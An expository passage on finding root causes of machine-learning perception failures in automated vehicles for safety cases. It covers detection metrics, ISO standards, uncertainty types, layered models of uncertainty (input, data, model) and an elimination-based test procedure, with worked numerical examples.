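# Finding the cause of machine-learning perception failures for a safety case, by layers of uncertainty

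## Perception errors, safety cases and kinds of uncertainty

In the safety engineering of machine learning, root-cause analysis of a perception failure means finding out why a component that interprets sensor data gets some of it wrong. The usual example is a pedestrian detector in an automated vehicle, which misses some people however carefully its developers build it. The developers have to account for these misses in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The remedy depends on the cause. More images of people in rain may help if the training data included too few, but they won't help if water on the lens hides the person.

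One way to find the cause of a perception failure is to group the possible causes by where uncertainty enters (the input, the data or the model) and rule them out by testing until one remains. The parts of this method come from separate literatures, and no standard appears to combine them into one procedure.

### Perception and its errors

A perception component turns raw sensor readings into a description of what is around the vehicle. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, describes a road-sign detector. A pre-processing step evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and may reject an image that is too dark to use. The detector then places a bounding box, a rectangle given by the coordinates of its corners, around each object, and a classifier labels the contents of each box. Further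 software merges these results with other information in a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to choose what the vehicle should do. Because the camera delivers a stream of frames, the vehicle normally gets several chances to detect the same sign.

The two basic perception errors are missed objects (false negatives), where the system doesn't detect a real object, and false detections (false positives), where it reports an object that isn't there. A box in the wrong place usually counts as both, since it covers no real object and leaves the real one without a box. Either error can cause a crash. A car that misses a stop sign may drive straight through, and Hawkins notes that a car that brakes because its detector labelled a tree or an advertising board as a stop sign risks being hit from behind.

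Suppose that annotators have gone through some test video and marked 200 appearances of a pedestrian, where one appearance means one person in one frame. The detector outputs 190 boxes. Of these, 180 match a marked pedestrian and 10 match nobody, which leaves 20 marked pedestrians without a box. Engineers summarise such a result with three ratios:

- Recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector found: 180/200 = 90%.
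- Miss rate, the share that it did not find: 20/200 = 10%, which is always one minus recall.
- Precision, the share of its detections that were right: 180/190, or about 94.7%.

These figures depend on the confidence threshold as well as the detector. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold the developers choose. With a lower threshold, the same detector might find 190 of the 200 pedestrians but produce 60 false boxes. Recall would rise to 95% and precision would drop to 76% (190/250). A recall figure therefore means little without the precision at the same threshold.

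The two errors also don't deserve equal weight. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a false negative may be harder for later processing to catch than a false positive, and may matter more to safety. Developers may therefore accept some scattered false positives in exchange for fewer misses. Burton also stresses how errors are distributed over time, which an average conceals. With the same 10% miss rate, the 20 misses above could be single frames of 20 different pedestrians, gaps short enough for tracking software to bridge, or they could be one pedestrian whom the detector lost for 20 frames in a row. At ten frames a second, that loss lasts two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres.

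### A claim, its argument and its evidence

The smallest possible safety case has one claim, one piece of evidence and an argument that connects them. An example of a claim, from the first safety requirement in Hawkins, is that the component correctly detects stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign stands within 80 metres. These numbers come from requirements for the whole vehicle. A safety analysis first sets how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, and engineers convert that into a probability of missing any one sign. They then work out how many frames of detection the decision component needs. The 80-metre distance depends on the vehicle's top speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road.

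The evidence might be a test in which the component succeeded in 96.2% of frames. The argument is the reasoning from this result to the claim: the test frames resemble the roads where the vehicle will drive, the annotators marked the signs correctly, and the software in the test is the software in the car. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, so a real safety case branches quickly. Engineers usually draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which divides claims, called goals, into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence, with context and assumptions attached at the side. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), an article from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, contains a GSN diagram for a machine-learned function.

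The argument may depend on the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. If they were, the chance of missing a sign in ten consecutive frames would be 0.05 to the tenth power, about one in ten trillion. But the same glare or overhanging branch is present in all ten frames, so misses cluster and the true chance could be many orders of magnitude larger. Hawkins's requirement on false detections raises a similar issue. Read naturally, it requires the component to report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames where none exists. At 30 frames a second, the remaining 1% could still produce a phantom sign about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if the decision component waits for several agreeing frames before it acts.

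Burton writes the general form of such a claim as a contract:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the environment and the vehicle's equipment, M(i) is the component's output for input i, and G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy. Nobody can check that the output satisfies G for every possible image. Burton therefore requires that, among inputs that satisfy A, the guarantee holds with at least a stated probability, called the acceptance criterion. The calculation weights each input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), the range of road types, weather and light for which the developers designed the system. This weighting is the weak point because nobody knows the true frequencies for something as varied as road traffic.

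### Three standards for road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published three documents that bear on a perception component in a car.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. It sets out how to avoid and control random hardware failures, such as memory faults, and systematic failures, such as software bugs.

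ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. These hazards come from either a specification insufficiency (a gap or error in what the developers asked the system to do) or a performance insufficiency (a limitation that makes the system's output worse than safety requires under certain conditions). The standard applies where a vehicle relies on complex sensors and algorithms for awareness of its situation. It excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

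ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the AI elements of a vehicle, including their insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. It describes safety-related properties that developers can use in an assurance claim.

A missed pedestrian is usually an insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448, because the camera and processor work correctly and the code runs as written, yet the person goes undetected. The standard's introduction gives as examples a function's inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variation in sensor input, and adds that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, so their details may change.

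### From cause to hazard

In an older model of dependability, a fault leads to an error, which leads to a failure. Burton adapts this to machine learning. In his version, a limit in the training data or the model's design leaves the trained model with an insufficiency, such as poor generalisation (wrong answers on inputs unlike the training examples) or poor robustness (different answers to nearly identical inputs). The insufficiency can lie dormant for thousands of kilometres, until an input contains a triggering condition, a feature of the environment that exposes the insufficiency and leads the model to produce a wrong output. Later software may still catch the error, perhaps by comparing the camera's result with radar or by checking whether a pedestrian's apparent movement is physically feasible. If it does not, the error leaves the component, the vehicle may act on it, and a hazard may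 result.

Burton applies the chain to a pedestrian detector and lists errors with their possible causes and countermeasures. Some of his entries, slightly simplified:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Remedy in design | Safeguard in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Poor robustness | Network oversensitive to minor changes in the input | Training on deliberately disturbed images | Certificates of robustness |
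| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Underspecified task | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False detection | Reliance on an accidental cue | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set | Checks on the output |
| False detection | Poor generalisation | Operating conditions that differ from the training data | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

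Two of the rows start with the same visible error, a missed pedestrian, but have different remedies, so the error alone is not enough to tell which row applies.

In a hypothetical test drive on a wet evening, a woman steps off the kerb, the detector outputs no box for twelve frames, and the test driver brakes. An engineer records the cause as "heavy rain". Rain is the triggering condition, and the detector might well have found her without it. A root cause is a property of the system, its data or its inputs whose correction would remove the insufficiency, and the engineer has not yet named one. Drops on the lens may have left too little of the woman in the image for any detector to find. The training set may have held few wet scenes, or its annotators may have skipped figures blurred by spray, so that training pushed the model towards ignoring such figures. The network may shrink each image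 until a distant person covers only a few pixels. Or it may have produced a box that the software discarded because its score was just under the threshold. Each of these explanations is compatible with heavy rain, but each calls for a different repair.

An engineer who stops at the trigger will also misjudge how far the problem extends. If the model depends on sharp outlines, then fog, motion blur and a dirty windscreen can expose the same insufficiency, but an engineer who has recorded rain as the cause will not check for them. The developers can keep the vehicle off the road in heavy rain, and this may be the quickest measure available. Burton counts restrictions on the operating context among the proper measures, but this one removes only one trigger and leaves the insufficiency in place.

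### Kinds of uncertainty

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) attributes performance limitations to missing knowledge and distinguishes three types of uncertainty. Its example is a camera system whose developers expect it to encounter only cars and pedestrians.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more knowledge would not remove. In the example, the next object is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1. Even a developer who knew these probabilities exactly could not be sure what the next object would be.

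Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. For a real pedestrian, Gansch and Adee assign 0.9 to the correct label, 0.005 to "car" and 0.045 to no detection at all. They assign the remaining 0.05 to "car or pedestrian". The classifier never outputs this entry, which represents the developers' ignorance of which of the two labels it will output. The chance of a correct label therefore lies between 0.90 and 0.95, and more testing would narrow the range.

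Ontological uncertainty is not knowing that a relevant factor exists. If developers never thought of people on mobility scooters, their model of the world has no category for them, which is a different problem from misjudging how common they are. More footage sorted into cars and pedestrians will not help. Gansch and Adee recommend analysing the domain more thoroughly, extending the perception model, and observing in the field after release. The 0.1 for "something else" is slightly odd because it puts a figure on something the developers by definition cannot count, so it is best read as a statement of belief.

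The boundaries between these kinds of uncertainty are not sharp. Gansch and Adee concede that epistemic and ontological uncertainty are hard to separate, and suggest the observer's surprise at new behaviour as a rough guide. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given model. Rain adds random noise to a camera image, for example, but a second sensor such as radar may show whether a person is there. Classifying a miss as aleatoric therefore does not show that nothing can be done about it.

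A detector's confidence score commonly indicates the uncertainty in an output, but it is useful only if it is calibrated. Burton explains that if scores are calibrated, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. A neural network's raw scores may not be calibrated. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, by contrast, uses the term "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of confidence in the safety argument itself, whether in its evidence, its reasoning, the appropriateness of its main claim or its continued validity over time. New test drives in the rain, for example, can reduce assurance uncertainty without changing the detector's outputs.

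The stop-sign test shows how the two can differ. Its 96.2% corresponds to a measured failure rate of 3.8%, which is the number of tested frames that break the guarantee divided by the number that satisfy the assumptions. Suppose the component fails in 2% of dry frames and 20% of rainy ones, and a tenth of the test frames were rainy. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and the component meets its 95% requirement. On roads where it rains in three frames out of ten, the same component fails in 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4% of frames and does not meet the requirement. The error was in the premise that the test frames resemble the road, and confidence scores on individual detections would not have exposed it. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, report from experiments that single figures for common performance metrics tend to be too favourable, and propose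 calculating probable bounds on the actual performance instead.

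## How uncertainty is divided into input, data and model layers

The stop-sign test was misleading because rain was less common in its frames than on the road, although nothing was wrong with the camera or the network. To search for causes systematically, engineers need a list of the places where something can go wrong. Of the several lists researchers have published, three suit a perception component. Burton and Herd built theirs to organise a safety argument, Kläs built his to estimate how likely a single output is to be wrong, and Czarnecki and Salay built theirs to trace how uncertainty reaches the output from its sources. The lists overlap a good deal but use some of the same words for different things, so "data problem" in a fault report may mean a muddy lens or a badly labelled training set.

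### Input space, data and model

Burton and Herd start from a classification that B. E. Lovell published in 1995 for human decision-making. Lovell sorted uncertainty by whether it comes from the world, the evidence or the decision maker. The world creates uncertainty because it is complex and people in it act unpredictably. Evidence may be imprecise, incomplete, ambiguous or deceptive. Decision makers add uncertainty when they forget things, run out of time or misunderstand the situation.

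In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd rename these categories environment, observations and technical system. They drop the word "evidence" because it already has a meaning in safety cases. They then adapt the categories to machine learning:

- Input space and task: uncertainty from the complexity of the situations that the component may meet and of the job it has to do.
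- Data: uncertainty from inaccuracies or gaps in the samples that developers use to train or test the model.
- ML model: uncertainty from the complexity of the model itself, such as its architecture or number of parameters.

Each category needs its own claims in the safety case, and Burton and Herd structure their argument accordingly. They treat a poor dataset as a form of specification insufficiency, so this category covers problems in the data as well as in the task. Nobody writes down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so the labelled examples serve as an implicit specification. Developers use machine learning because they cannot specify the behaviour they want, yet they must then specify the conditions under which the learned behaviour is safe. Burton called this the specification paradox in a talk on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*.

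Uncertainty in the task can pass into the data and from there into the model. Suppose the requirements ask for the detection of "pedestrians" without settling whether a person pushing a bicycle is one. The developers don't know how many such people to film, and film few. Some annotators label them as pedestrians and others as cyclists. The network trains on these contradictory examples and gives such people a middling pedestrian score, which on the road falls just below the detection threshold. The engineer who investigates sees a low score from the model, but the cause lies in the requirements. If the same annotators labelled the test set, the test may also hide the problem, because some of the people the detector missed have no pedestrian label and are not counted as misses. Burton and Herd propose, as one remedy for an unclear concept of a pedestrian, changing the task so that the component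 must detect every obstacle, human or not.

Whether a model is too simple or too complex also depends on the task and the dataset. A harder task needs more training examples and a more expressive model. A model that is too simple, or trained on too little data, misses relevant features of the scene, while one that is too complex for a simple task fits irrelevant noise. Burton conceded in the same talk that causes can be so entangled that developers may not be able to identify them directly, and he recommended systematic safety analysis supported by targeted experiments.

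### The onion model

Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes an "onion layer model" with three shells, which he developed with A. M. Vollmer. The core, model fit, covers the error that remains when the model works on good inputs of the kind it was built for. The next shell, data quality, covers the additional error that appears when inputs are worse, for instance because of low resolution, bad light or poor focus. The outermost shell, scope compliance, covers the chance that someone is using the model outside the conditions its developers intended.

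The amount that belongs to data quality comes from a subtraction. Take a pedestrian detector and an invented test set that represents its intended scope:

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, clean lens | 1,200 | 48 | 4% |
| Rain, clean lens | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Clear weather, dirty lens | 300 | 72 | 24% |
| All | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |

Model fit accounts for the 4% of people that the detector misses in good conditions. The overall miss rate is 9%, so data quality accounts for the other 5 percentage points. The same method divides those 5 points between rain and dirt. At a 4% miss rate, the detector would have missed 20 people in the rain instead of 60, so rain adds 40 misses, or 2 points. It would have missed 12 people through the dirty lens instead of 72, so dirt adds 60 misses, or 3 points.

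Scope compliance works differently because it is a probability, not a measured extra error. If there is a 2% chance that the car is outside its scope, and nobody knows how the detector performs there, a cautious engineer can assume that it misses everyone. The upper estimate is then 0.98 × 9% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 10.8%. Kläs gives the example of a sign recogniser tested on German signs and then used in the United States. A model can also end up outside its scope because the signs in its own country change. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a model whose scope was the German signs of 2016 was out of date a year later.

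The core layer can be divided further. Bias is error from a model too simple for the task, and variance is error from the particular examples used to train the model. More training data can reduce variance, while a more complex model can reduce bias but increase variance. The rest is irreducible error, which does not depend on the model.

The subtraction separates conditions but not their causes, which is a weakness when searching for root causes. Suppose the developers in the example add wet scenes to the training set, retrain, and halve the misses in rain from 60 to 30 with no change in the other rows. The overall miss rate drops to 7.5%, and the share attributed to data quality drops from 5 points to 3.5, even though the rain on the lens and in the air is the same as before. At least 1.5 of the points that the subtraction attributed to the inputs could therefore be removed by changing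 the training set, and the engineer could not have learned this from the first table.

The border between the second and third shells also depends on the scope the developers choose. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI*, tested a pedestrian detector in a simulator. Its scope was city driving in Germany, in a wide variety of weather, with pedestrians at most 25 metres away. Rain was therefore a matter of quality, and a pedestrian at 30 metres was out of scope. If they had restricted the scope to dry roads, the same miss in the rain would have moved from the second shell to the third.

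None of this is a defect for Kläs's purpose. A vehicle deciding whether to slow down needs an estimate of how reliable the detector's current output is, and rain is a good warning sign regardless of why the detector performs badly in it. Kläs and his colleagues later turned the model into "uncertainty wrappers", software that estimates this reliability from outside the detector.

### The perception triangle

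Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, borrow their approach from the science of measurement. The true value of a physical quantity is generally unknowable, so measurement specialists list every source of uncertainty in their procedure and instruments and assess each one. Czarnecki and Salay want the same for perception. Accuracy on a test set is only one item in this assessment, which also covers the quality of the test set and how well it represents conditions on the road.

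The perception triangle has the real world, the sensor data and the concept at its corners. The concept of a pedestrian, for example, includes a person's position, posture and movement, and a definition links it to people on real roads. In perception, sensors record a scene in the real world, and an algorithm interprets the data in terms of the concept. The algorithm may leave several states possible even when the pedestrian is in fact standing still.

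With supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, there are two such triangles. In development, people label recorded sensor data, and training turns the labelled data into a model. In operation, the finished model interprets new sensor data by itself. Czarnecki and Salay identify seven factors that affect the result:

1. Conceptual uncertainty. People may understand the concept differently, which makes it unclear which scenes to record and how to label them. Expert review can reveal this, as can a count of how often labellers disagree.
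2. Coverage of situations and scenarios in development. The recorded scenes may leave out parts of the concept or of the ODD, or contain too few examples. Extra labels for features such as clothing and light let developers count what they have, but only extensive testing in the field will turn up scenes that nobody thought of.
3. Situation or scenario uncertainty. Distance, darkness, clutter or a parked van can hide the thing that the component has to perceive.
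4. Sensor properties. Range, resolution, noise, calibration and placement limit how much information the sensors capture.
5. Labelling uncertainty. Labellers may disagree because the concept is vague or because the recording shows too little. They also make slips.
6. Model uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly what the model has learned or how it will decide in operation. This depends on the type and capacity of the model, the training data and the training procedure.
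7. Operational domain uncertainty. Scenes on the road may differ from those in training, and so may the sensors, for example if a camera on a production car is out of alignment.

Unlike the onion model, the triangle includes the human labeller. This matters because a poor image can cause errors in both labelling and detection. Suppose a woman at dusk covers only a few pixels of a recorded frame. An annotator overlooks her, so training treats her as background. When the car later meets a similar figure, the poor image makes that person hard to detect, and the model has also learned to ignore such shapes. A better camera on the car would fix only part of the problem, because the old labels would still be wrong.

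In their position paper, Czarnecki and Salay do not measure how much any factor contributes. They leave that, and methods to control the factors, to later work. The seven factors are best used as a checklist of possible causes.

### Where the schemes disagree

The clearest conflict in terminology is over "data quality". In the onion model, it means the quality of the inputs a component receives in operation. In most other discussions of machine learning, it would suggest the quality of the training set, which has no shell of its own in the onion model. Gerber and colleagues call the data-quality shell "input quality", which is clearer, and give rain and a dirty camera lens as examples.

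Burton and Herd's category of observations is ambiguous in a different way. It includes sensor imperfections such as limited resolution, limited field of view and signal noise, but when they adapt it to machine learning, it becomes the samples that developers use for training and testing. A noisy camera and a mislabelled training image therefore fall into the same category, although the first requires changes to the vehicle and the second requires changes to the dataset.

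No published scheme seems to put the boundaries exactly where they are needed to find root causes. The following division combines all three. The input layer consists of the task, the operating environment and what the sensors deliver in operation. The data layer consists of the recorded and labelled datasets that developers use to train and test the model. The model layer consists of the architecture, the training procedure, the trained weights, the post-processing and the form in which the model runs on the vehicle.

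| Layer | Burton and Herd | Kläs | Czarnecki and Salay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Input space and task, plus the sensor part of observations | Data quality and scope compliance | Conceptual uncertainty, situation uncertainty, sensor properties, operational domain uncertainty |
| Data | Data | No separate shell | Coverage in development, labelling uncertainty |
| Model | ML model | Model fit | Model uncertainty |

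The table shows the nearest matches, some of which are rough. In the onion model, model fit includes any harm done by bad labels during training. Operational domain uncertainty is a mismatch between the road and the training set. Its cause lies in the input layer if a driver takes the car into a country it was not designed for, and in the data layer if the car is within its ODD but the developers failed to record that kind of street.

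Whether a recording belongs to the input layer or the data layer depends on how it is used, not on what it contains. A blurred frame belongs to the input layer when the car has to act on it, and to the data layer once someone stores it in a training or test set. If the same poor camera recorded both the live frames and the stored images, its defect affects both layers, and replacing the camera on the car will not improve the stored images.

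The last part of the model layer is the form in which the model runs on the vehicle, which is easy to overlook. To fit a network onto a small processor, engineers may remove some of its connections or calculate with less precise numbers. Burton and Herd say that a safety argument must examine the effects of such changes, because test results from the original network may not hold for the one in the car.

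### Where uncertainty arises and whether knowledge could remove it

The layers describe where uncertainty arises, whereas "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe whether more knowledge could remove it. The input layer therefore can't be equated with aleatoric uncertainty, or the other layers with epistemic uncertainty. Researchers who advise governments have long separated the two distinctions. *Defining uncertainty* (Walker et al., 2003), from which Burton and Herd take their general definition of uncertainty, proposed a matrix with separate dimensions for the location, level and nature of uncertainty. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes context, data and model among its categories of location, which are close to the three layers here.

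*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the true answer Y among all cases with the available input x. Everything else that makes a prediction uncertain is epistemic. In the paper's example of a fair die, someone who knows nothing about the throw faces purely aleatoric uncertainty. If they could measure every relevant movement of the die, the result would be determined and the aleatoric uncertainty would be zero.

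For a pedestrian detector, let x be a dark patch in a camera image. Suppose that the patch is a person in 70% of the real scenes that produce it, and a post in the other 30%. With Y equal to 1 for a person and 0 for a post, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A million more labelled camera images would not lower it, because the patch looks the same in both cases. Now suppose that the detector also uses radar, and that 98% of scenes with the same patch and a radar echo typical of a person do contain a person. The variance for those scenes is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Adding a sensor, with no change to the street, has removed a large part of the uncertainty that looked irreducible.

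Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can both occur within one layer. Gruber and colleagues report that J. Gawlikowski and others class measurement errors and noise as aleatoric, but the variability of real-world situations as epistemic. On that view, the input layer contains both, since it includes sensor noise and unfamiliar traffic. In the data layer, a lack of wet scenes is epistemic because the developers can film some. A stored frame too dark for any annotator to tell a person from a post has the same ambiguity as the patch above, and more labelling will not resolve it.

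The model layer can also produce uncertainty that looks aleatoric. Suppose a network shrinks each image before it looks for people, and at the smaller size a distant child and a litter bin become identical. Given only the shrunken image, the variance is above zero and training cannot remove it. The variance may be close to zero given the original image, and an engineer can remove the extra uncertainty by changing the architecture. Gruber and colleagues also argue that developers cannot safely ignore model uncertainty just because their network is flexible enough to approximate almost any function. The common view that they can assumes that the model always receives every relevant feature without measurement error, which is often untrue.

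They also doubt that every source of uncertainty is either aleatoric or epistemic. Omitted variables, faulty measurements and changes between training and deployment do not clearly belong to either kind. This is a reason for caution with methods that use an entropy formula to split a model's uncertainty into these two parts, since the result depends on the model and does little to identify which layer is responsible.

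The distinction still has a practical use. Gruber and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and others on active learning, in which developers choose which unlabelled examples to pay someone to label. Examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than a random selection did, while examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. A team that keeps missing people in dark patches like the one above would therefore waste money on more labels for the same kind of image. If the camera never captured the difference between the person and the post, the team needs to change the input layer, for example by adding a radar or better headlights. If the camera captured the difference but the network discarded it by shrinking the image, the team needs to change the model layer.

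## Finding a cause by elimination, with a worked example

A team whose detector misses people in dark patches can change the sensors, the training set or the network. To find out which change would help, it can improve one of the three, leave the others unchanged and count how many of the missed people the detector now finds. If an improvement makes no difference, the team has a reason, though not always a good one, to rule out that cause.

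### The nearest published methods

No published procedure appears to test the layers of a perception component in a set order. Burton's safety analysis comes closest. It can work forward from possible weaknesses in the model to the hazards they might create, as in failure mode and effects analysis, or back from particular failures found in validation to their causes and the improvements that would prevent them. He sorts the evidence into four categories: measured failure rates, tests of specific properties of the model, safeguards in operation, and changes to the design. But he does not say whether to examine the input, the data or the model first, and he calls the order in which developers collect evidence "somewhat arbitrary" because they repeat the cycle.

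Most published analyses of detector failures show where a detector fails but seldom why. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work that breaks errors down by type, camera viewpoint, weather, sensor noise, distance and occlusion. The tool TIDE, for example, sorts detection errors into six types and calculates how much each affects the overall score.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that is closer to diagnosis. The method predicts what a robot's perception system would output under each suspected fault, such as motion blur or a damaged sensor. It also uses the robot's control commands to make the faults easier to detect and tell apart.

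The procedure described below is a synthesis of ideas from these works and from the theory of safety arguments.

### Causes fixed in advance

An analysis can settle the cause before any testing starts, simply through its assumptions. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area marked with a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and further software confirms a sign if the network found it in at least 6 of 12 images. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability p, the chance of seven or more misses is

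P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k from 7 to 12

With p = 0.1, this is about 0.00005, which is within the limit. It reaches the limit at about p = 0.124, so Pai leaves a margin by requiring the network to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images.

To simplify the illustration, Pai assumes that the camera works normally, is calibrated and firmly mounted, and captures the scene faithfully. He also assumes that no data is corrupted as it passes through the system and that pre-processing adds nothing harmful. Under these assumptions, only the learned component can cause a miss. They are reasonable for deriving a requirement for the network, as Pai does, but an engineer who used them in an investigation would rule out the other causes without checking them. Suppose that dirt on the lens hides the signs throughout one taxi operation in 1,000. The system would then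 miss signs at least five times as often as the assessment allows, even with a perfect network. An engineer who attributed these misses to the network would order more training, which could not prevent them.

A plausible label for a failure can also mislead. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd warn that failures from out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike those in the training set) are hard to tell apart from failures with other causes. Suppose that a detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians, and that an alarm for unfamiliar inputs goes off for 30 of the 100 it missed and 270 of the 900 it found. The rate is 30% in both groups, so the alarm gives no reason to blame any of the misses on something unfamiliar, such as a pedestrian's clothing or posture. Burton and Herd add that out-of-distribution inputs are rare and hard to define, and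 they recommend targeted experiments to find out whether these inputs lead to errors and how often they occur on the road.

### The procedure

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the causes that could explain the misses, with at least one from each of the input, data and model layers.
2. Work out what the team should observe if each cause were the true one, and look for observations on which the causes disagree.
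3. Run a substitution test: replace one element with a better version, hold the rest fixed and count how many misses disappear.
4. Keep a cause if its substitution recovers a substantial number of misses. Reject it only if the number is too small to matter and the test was sensitive enough to reveal a larger one.
5. Repair the suspected cause in the real system and test again on data that nobody used in the investigation.

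Existing checklists can help in listing possible causes. The template for a machine-learned sensor in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) covers the model and data layers, with questions about whether the algorithms are suitable and whether the training and validation data is extensive and good enough. The seven factors of Czarnecki and Salay add the sensors and the scene.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) shows how to derive different predictions from rival causes. It studies small models that answer questions about images in words and sometimes fail simple questions about a driving scene. In a "perceptual failure", the model's last layer does not contain the visual information in a simple (linear) form. In a "cognitive failure", the information is there, but the model does not connect it to the right words. The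 paper points out that both failures produce the same wrong answer but need different remedies. To distinguish them, it uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the last layer. If missing information were the only problem, the probe and the model should be about equally accurate. If the probe succeeds where the model fails, the information must be present. The study found this pattern more often for some kinds of question, including certain tests of counting and orientation, than for others.

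A high score from the probe shows that the information reached the last layer, but a low score doesn't show whether or where information was lost. The camera may not have captured the detail, the network may have discarded it, or the last layer may hold it in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read.

A result favours one cause over another to the extent that the first makes it more likely. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends confirmation measures for safety cases on this principle, to check how far the evidence also supports the opposite claim. Suppose an engineer thinks the number of people a detector misses would double in rain with probability 0.90 if the training set had too few wet scenes, and 0.85 if there was water on the lens. The ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so the doubling hardly favours either cause. The team then films the same scenes with a second camera whose lens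 is dry. The engineer expects the detector to find most of the missed people with probability 0.8 if the lens was the cause, and 0.1 if the training set was. Finding them would therefore favour the lens by 8 to 1. These probabilities are only judgements, but writing them down before the test makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

When a team rejects a cause, it should also record why. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each doubt about a safety case with its rationale and underlying assumptions, especially if the doubt is dismissed, so that reviewers can check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change. For example, a team that ruled out the lens after tests in light rain would have to reconsider it if the vehicle later operated in heavier rain.

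The last step is needed because a substitution test is often artificial. For example, a laboratory camera may be too large or fragile for the car, and the production camera used instead may fix fewer of the missed detections. Burton likewise requires developers to measure a design change's effect through new failure rates and targeted tests. Burton and Herd say that an update that improves one property of a model must not unacceptably degrade another. The retest therefore has to include dry and daytime scenes, where the old detector may have worked well.

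### Which test to run first

If there is only one cause, each test is certain to recognise it, and the team stops as soon as it finds it, the lowest expected cost comes from running the tests in order of cost divided by the chance of success. Suppose a team estimates the following:

| Test | Cost in days | Chance that this is the cause | Cost ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the labels of the test set | 2 | 10% | 20 |
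| Substitute a better camera | 5 | 40% | 12.5 |
| Retrain on more night scenes | 15 | 50% | 30 |

The team tests the camera first, which takes 5 days. There is a 60% chance that it will then need to check the labels, which takes 2 days, and a 50% chance that it will also need to retrain, which takes 15 days. The expected time is therefore 5 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 15 = 13.7 days. Starting with retraining, which tests the most likely cause, then testing the camera and finally the labels would take an expected 15 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 17.7 days.

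But some tests depend on the results of others. Every substitution test counts misses against the labels of the test set. If an annotator marked a reflection in a puddle as a person, the detector is correct not to report a person there, and a better camera or network should not recover this "miss". The labels should therefore be tested first, even though their ratio is higher than the camera's. That order takes 2 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 14 days on average, only 0.3 days more than the fastest order.

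Investigators should usually check the input next. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* notes that faults early in a perception pipeline spread to later stages. A sound network that receives smeared images will look like a poor one, and a team that started with the network could spend months making it tolerate smears that a wiper would have removed.

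In practice a failure may have several causes, so the team should not stop at the first one it finds. The calculation helps the team decide where to begin, but if they stopped after a successful camera test, they would not learn what the missing night scenes contributed.

### Eliminative induction in safety cases

The idea that a claim becomes more credible as people remove reasons to doubt it goes back to Francis Bacon, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed it in the twentieth century. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) applied this principle, called eliminative induction, to safety cases. They call each reason for doubt a defeater and distinguish three types.

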